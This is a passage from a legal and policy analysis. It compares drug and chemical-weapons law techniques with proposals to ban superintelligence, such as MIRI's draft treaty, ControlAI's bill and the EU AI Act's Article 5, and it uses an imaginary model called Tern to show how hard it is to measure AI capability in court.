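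Developers can also get better results from a finished model by giving it more computing power when people use it, so that it can reason for longer or try many answers and choose the best. This does not count as training, however much computing power it uses. Inspectors could see that the chips were busy, but the drafters accept that it is much harder to tell whether a model is doing dangerous work than whether somebody is training a new one.

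In August 2025 they thought this problem was manageable, because existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. If METR is right that AI use in research explains most of the recent speed-up, that judgement now looks out of date.

### The drafters' reply: restrict the research too

The draft treaty deals with better methods by restricting research into them. Article VIII covers work that would "significantly increase" the abilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed to build it. It also covers training spread across many small sites and the design of more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

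These words of degree bring back the uncertainty that the numbers were meant to avoid. But an AI researcher, unlike a seller of drug analogues, could ask the treaty's research division whether a project is prohibited before starting it. This is an advantage, though the division might have to answer thousands of such questions, and it could later change which research is prohibited.

Scher and colleagues argue that verification is feasible because few people can do this research. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds may be critical. Governments could interview these people, track their jobs and protect whistleblowers. But the drafters admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice, and interviews reveal less as AI systems do more of the research.

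Under the treaty, the technical body would also test models from the monitored range to see what each level of training can produce, and then propose new limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately for up to thirty days. This power could make a considerable difference, since American officials took about a year to restrict the A800 chip. To keep the change beyond thirty days, the director would need approval from an Executive Council. At first the Council would consist only of the United States and China, and either could refuse.

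### Who would decide whether somebody had broken the rules?

Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty pairs a general ban with detailed lists or limits that guide inspections. A superintelligence built with very few computing operations would violate Article I, just as an unlisted nerve agent made for war violates the Convention. But the treaty forbids steps towards superintelligence only "as described in this Agreement". A new method that the later articles don't cover might therefore remain lawful until it produced a superintelligence, unless officials updated the rules in time.

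In ControlAI's bill, the list of resources plays a similar role to the chemical schedules, because it determines who must keep records and report. Adding an item to the list of skills or the list of accelerants instead makes more conduct criminal.

The Home Secretary would make the early decisions under the British bill. Inspectors could enter business premises and test a model without letting the company watch, so that developers could not train later models to pass the same tests. If a listed skill were approaching a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop work for up to six months, even if the company had broken no rule. The order could be renewed. A criminal court would decide guilt, so a developer might learn an official's view of its model early but get a binding answer only at trial.

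MIRI's draft treaty gives most decisions to the United States and China. Inspectors from both countries must approve each monitored training run, so the developer knows before starting whether the run is allowed. But a challenge inspection requires the Council's unanimous agreement, so on the draft's wording either country could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection.

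The drafters expect American and Chinese intelligence agencies to watch each other in any case. If a member state has credible evidence of a superintelligence project, Article XII lets it sabotage or bomb the facilities involved as a last resort. The Council would review whether the attack was justified, but in an emergency it could do so after the attack, and one of its two members might be the attacker.

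## Applying the drug and chemical tests to an AI model

An imaginary AI model helps show what each of the six techniques would require in practice. Suppose a company called Northfield trains a language model, Tern, with 9 × 10^24 operations. Much of Tern's training text comes from a stronger model, which Northfield rents over the internet and officials have put on a list of restricted systems. In the last stage of training, Northfield tunes Tern for AI research, so that it can plan experiments, write training code and interpret results. Northfield intends to use Tern itself and sell access to other developers. Its managers sincerely believe that this is safe.

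| Technique | A rule of this kind | What the authorities must prove | Does Northfield know the answer before training ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | No training above 10^25 operations | The number of operations | Yes, if the rule says which operations count |
| Family definition | No model trained on the weights or outputs of a listed model | Where Tern's weights and training text came from | Yes |
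| Similarity | No model "substantially similar" to a listed model | That the two models are alike | No |
| Effect | No model that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | What Tern can do | No |
| Purpose | No model able to do AI research, unless the developer has a permitted purpose and works on a matching scale | What Northfield intends | Mostly, though a court may classify the purpose differently |
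| Seller's knowledge | No supply to a customer who the supplier knows will use it for forbidden research | What the supplier knew about the customer | Only for sales that happen before then |

### What training records can prove

Northfield can calculate the number of operations before training starts, and inspectors can later check it against Northfield's records. Tern uses 10 per cent fewer operations than would trigger the pause in the American bill, but nine times as many as MIRI's draft treaty allows.

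The count is less certain if it includes the rented model's work. Suppose that model used 2 × 10^24 operations to write Tern's training text. Adding them brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the American limit. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and one of its recitals treats generating synthetic data as part of training. MIRI's definition arguably excludes those operations. If they do count, Northfield needs the figure from its supplier, which may not want to reveal it.

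A limit of 10^25 operations that excludes the rented model's work does not cover Tern, even though Northfield tuned it for exactly the work that worries legislators. The same limit covers a weather-forecasting model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train and cannot plan an experiment. Any fixed limit will also become less effective as training methods improve.

The closest AI equivalent of a drug family's chemical structure is a model's design. Most language models share the same design, the transformer, so banning it would cover harmless products along with dangerous ones. A more useful test is ancestry, meaning which earlier models were used to make a model. The abandoned American control on model weights used ancestry to cover fine-tuned and compressed versions of certain models. Northfield knows which model wrote its training text, and the supplier's logs can confirm it.

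However, ancestry is weak evidence of danger. The rule in the table would ban a small customer-service model trained on a few thousand of the listed model's answers. It might also ban a model trained on public web pages if some of them contained the listed model's writing and nobody had noticed. Requiring a minimum share of such text would protect these developers, but Northfield could then stay just below it. The rule would also miss an equally capable model trained entirely on human writing.

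### No agreed measure of likeness

In the 1,4-butanediol litigation, the experts agreed on every atom in the two molecules but disagreed on whether their structures were substantially similar. Experts comparing Tern with a listed model would have even less to agree on. Two developers can train the same design on the same text from different random starting points and get models that behave alike but have very different weights. A little further training can also give a model a new skill while barely changing most of its weights. Comparing weights may show that one model is a copy of another, but it is little help in determining whether two independently trained models can do the same things.

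A court would probably compare test results instead. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is no good scale for this. On a good scale, one extra unit would always mean the same improvement, as one extra degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. Existing tests measure things related to a model's capability, but one extra unit on them doesn't always mean the same improvement.

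The best-known measure is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated it for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models with horizons of 5 and 20 minutes may therefore be almost equally capable, even though the same fourfold difference puts a model with a four-hour horizon clearly ahead of one with a one-hour horizon. A law that treated two models as similar whenever one had at least half the other's horizon would be much stricter in some ranges than in others.

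The estimates for individual models are also imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, which should improve estimates for the most capable models. But in ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data, a plausible systematic error in the human completion times changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the rate at which they double changed by less than 10 per cent. The data are therefore much better evidence of the field's rate of progress than of an individual model's capability, which a court considering Tern would need to assess.

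Because there is so little agreement on what to compare, a similarity rule could err in both directions. One expert might find Tern similar to the listed model because both write good code, a standard that would also ban many harmless programming assistants. Another might focus on the differences between their weights and clear a model just as dangerous as the listed one.

### Testing whether Tern can do AI research

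An effect test avoids the question of likeness, but someone has to measure the effect. The full title of the latest report by METR's staff, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the length of task that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. That trend mainly concerns work with checkable answers, such as programming.

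METR also tried tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There were few judgement tasks, and most of the human completion times in the new set were estimates.

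Suppose Tern performs like the newest of these models. The tests could show that it can write and debug training code, which would be enough to convict Northfield if the statute banned automating any step of AI research. They would also suggest that Tern is still poor at choosing what to investigate, which would help Northfield if the statute banned only the automation of the whole process. They could not show whether Tern "greatly" accelerates research, because that also depends on how Northfield's staff work and what they did before they had Tern.

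AI models with high test scores do not always do ordinary work well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own research and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capability.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examined data from inside OpenAI. After an adjustment, he found that the company's models could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate. An estimate based on METR's chart was nearly nine hours, 33 times as long. Both figures could be right because they are for different kinds of work, but a prosecutor would cite the longer one and the defence the shorter.

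Developers also hold much of the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was unusually well informed because Anthropic gave METR access to internal information. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. A court could order a company to disclose such evidence in private, but the evidence would still be ambiguous. METR says much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

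It may be even harder to show that a model lacks an ability. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. A large company can afford this, but Northfield might not be able to. If the law made developers prove that their models were safe, small companies might fail for lack of money.

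Legislators would also have to decide how often a model must succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that are not steaming. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of each question. The researchers chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so these figures do not show how often models fail at simple tasks in general, and the exam did not test any dangerous ability.

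Whether a model can do something once and how reliably it does it are different measurements. Suppose the model Tern breaks into a test network on one attempt in four. That is probably enough to make it dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. If Tern produces a sound research plan on one attempt in four, it has not fully automated the work, because somebody still has to find the good plan among the bad ones. Under a rule that bans any model "capable of" a task, a single success might be enough for a ban in both cases.

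Northfield can test unfinished versions of Tern during training, but the final tuning may add the ability the company was testing for. Northfield therefore cannot be sure it has stayed within the law until it already possesses the finished model. Even then, the test result may not stay valid, because Tern may become more capable when a customer gives it new tools or better instructions. British laboratories, by contrast, can establish a compound's psychoactive effect once and rely on the result for later batches.

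### Developers who intend no harm

The general purpose criterion works for chemical weapons because people who release poison over a village generally intend to harm people. But many people who want to ban superintelligence fear that a company will build a system for ordinary commercial reasons and then lose control of it. If an AI rule based on purpose permitted research, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, the company's good intentions would protect it. The rule would still cover a criminal group that trained a much weaker model for fraud.

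A ban on unapproved AI research by models, like the one in ControlAI's draft bill, would apply regardless of the developer's motive. The data Northfield used to tune Tern would then be good evidence that Northfield wanted a model for AI research, but not that it meant to leave the model unsupervised. The rule might wrongly cover a university that tunes a small model to study how such systems fail. It might also miss a general-purpose model that unintentionally turned out to be good at research.

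The Convention's condition on quantity may be easier to adapt to AI than its condition on purpose. If Northfield employs ten researchers and runs 50,000 copies of Tern day and night, the scale does not fit its claim that Tern merely assists its staff, just as 300 tonnes of chlorine does not fit the needs of a small waterworks. Inspectors could estimate the number of copies from the computing power in use, without having to establish anyone's intentions. But they could do this only once Tern was running, and a large number of copies might be answering customers' harmless questions.

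A rule about the seller's knowledge would first apply to the company that rented out the stronger model. Millions of requests for worked solutions to AI research problems would be a red flag, like a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer. The supplier could therefore stop Northfield before Tern existed, although a nervous supplier might also cut off university researchers who make unusual requests. The rule would apply to Northfield when it sold access to Tern. It would not cover Northfield's own use of Tern, which involves no sale but may matter most.

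### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union already has an AI ban in force. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits a list of practices, most of which it defines by what a system does to people. They include:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm
- scoring people on their behaviour or traits so that they suffer unjustified treatment
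- predicting that somebody will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images
- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to sort people by sensitive traits such as race or religion
- identifying people in public in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions

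The clause on manipulation covers techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, so authorities can rely on either intention or result. The Analogue Act's clauses on actual and intended effects give prosecutors a similar choice.

Two further bans began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). They come from an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The first covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The second covers systems that generate or manipulate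 child sexual abuse material, with an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These are effect tests, but they are much easier to apply than a test for automating AI research. An investigator can give an app a photograph of a consenting colleague, look at the result and check whether the app asked about consent. Some cases will be doubtful because an image can be more or less "realistic", but most of them can be decided without a scale of AI capability.

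Article 5 of the EU AI Act mainly prohibits placing certain AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. It separately excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the Commission accepts that developers may experiment with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product.

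Northfield could therefore train Tern in Berlin without breaching Article 5. Using the model in its own offices might count as putting it into service, because the Act's definition includes a provider's own use, but AI research is not one of the prohibited practices. If Northfield never sold Tern and used it only for scientific research, it could argue that the Act did not apply to the model at all. Lawmakers had good reason to exclude research when they were thinking of manipulative apps and face recognition, which mostly harm people once somebody uses them. The same exclusion would defeat a law against superintelligence, since the danger might arise inside the laboratory.

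The digital rights network EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export systems that Article 5 bans from sale in the EU. It also objects that lawmakers rushed the two new bans through instead of using the procedure that Article 112 of the Act already provided for such changes.

### Precise limits or flexible words?

The lawyer Katalina Hernández thinks a ban modelled on Article 5 would let companies "treat fines as a cost of doing business".

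*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (Hernández, 2025) begins with proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. If the law applied only once extinction had happened, nobody would be left to enforce it. Hernández therefore wants to ban precursors, the measurable conditions or abilities that make extinction possible. The essay proposes precise limits and strict liability, under which the authorities need not prove intent or carelessness.

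Hernández argues that society can survive a court confusing murder with manslaughter, but perhaps not a wrong decision about an extremely dangerous AI system. Hernández also compares AI developers to multinationals that stay just within tax law while avoiding most of the tax it was meant to collect. Northfield fits this description well if it chose 9 × 10^24 operations to stay below the limit.

The objection to outcome definitions is weaker against the recent proposals. The American bill and MIRI's treaty define superintelligence by what a system could do, so officials would not have to wait for the disaster. They would still find it very hard to prove that a system could do those things.

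Hernández bases the case for precise limits on nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but there is no comparable unit for the abilities Hernández lists, such as replicating autonomously or deceiving people systematically. Training operations can be counted, but Hernández regards limits on them as a blunt substitute that company lawyers would help their clients avoid. The nuclear figure is also mainly a guide for inspectors, and a state that has promised not to build nuclear weapons would still break its promise by making one with 7 kilograms. Nuclear law therefore resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention, in which numbers help with inspection but do not define the whole ban.

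Strict liability would be fair to Northfield under a limit on operations, because the company can count them in advance. It would be much harsher under a capability test, because Northfield might test Tern carefully for months, find nothing, and still be liable when a customer got it to run an entire research project. Supporters could answer that companies would have a strong reason to stay well short of the prohibited capability, and would gain nothing by avoiding tests. Hernández cites American export law as a precedent, but it supports only part of the proposal. A company can face a civil penalty for exporting a listed item without a licence, whatever it intended, but a criminal conviction requires wilfulness.

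The essay responds to TsviBT, a writer who asked whether fuzzy definitions of artificial general intelligence are really a problem "when the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time". American courts have applied the phrase "substantially similar" for decades, and flexible wording would give Northfield no numerical limit to stop just below. But when experts disagree, a flexible standard can lead to inconsistent verdicts, as it did in the XLR-11 trials, where juries reached different verdicts on the same substance. Experts on AI models have even less common ground. A university with a small, harmless model might also give up its research to avoid the risk of prosecution.

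Neither precise nor flexible wording helps if a law targets the wrong thing. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, calls this "governance misspecification". Legislators usually regulate something they can describe, such as a type of machine, assuming it is a good proxy for the harm they want to prevent. That assumption may be wrong from the start because they misunderstood the technology, or it may become wrong as the technology changes. The review cites American rules on drones and self-driving cars in the early 2010s, some of which covered too much or too little and proved inefficient or were repealed.

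Both problems could arise with Tern. A limit on training operations may have been a reasonable proxy for a limit on ability when developers trained their models mainly on human writing, but it became a worse one once they could train on a stronger model's answers. A ban on models that "greatly accelerate" research may be mistaken from the start, because it treats acceleration as a property of the model alone, when it also depends on the tools, staff and number of copies running. More accurate tests of Tern alone would not correct that mistake. Flexible wording can fail in the same way, since a ban on anything "substantially similar" to today's restricted models would miss a dangerous system that worked quite differently.
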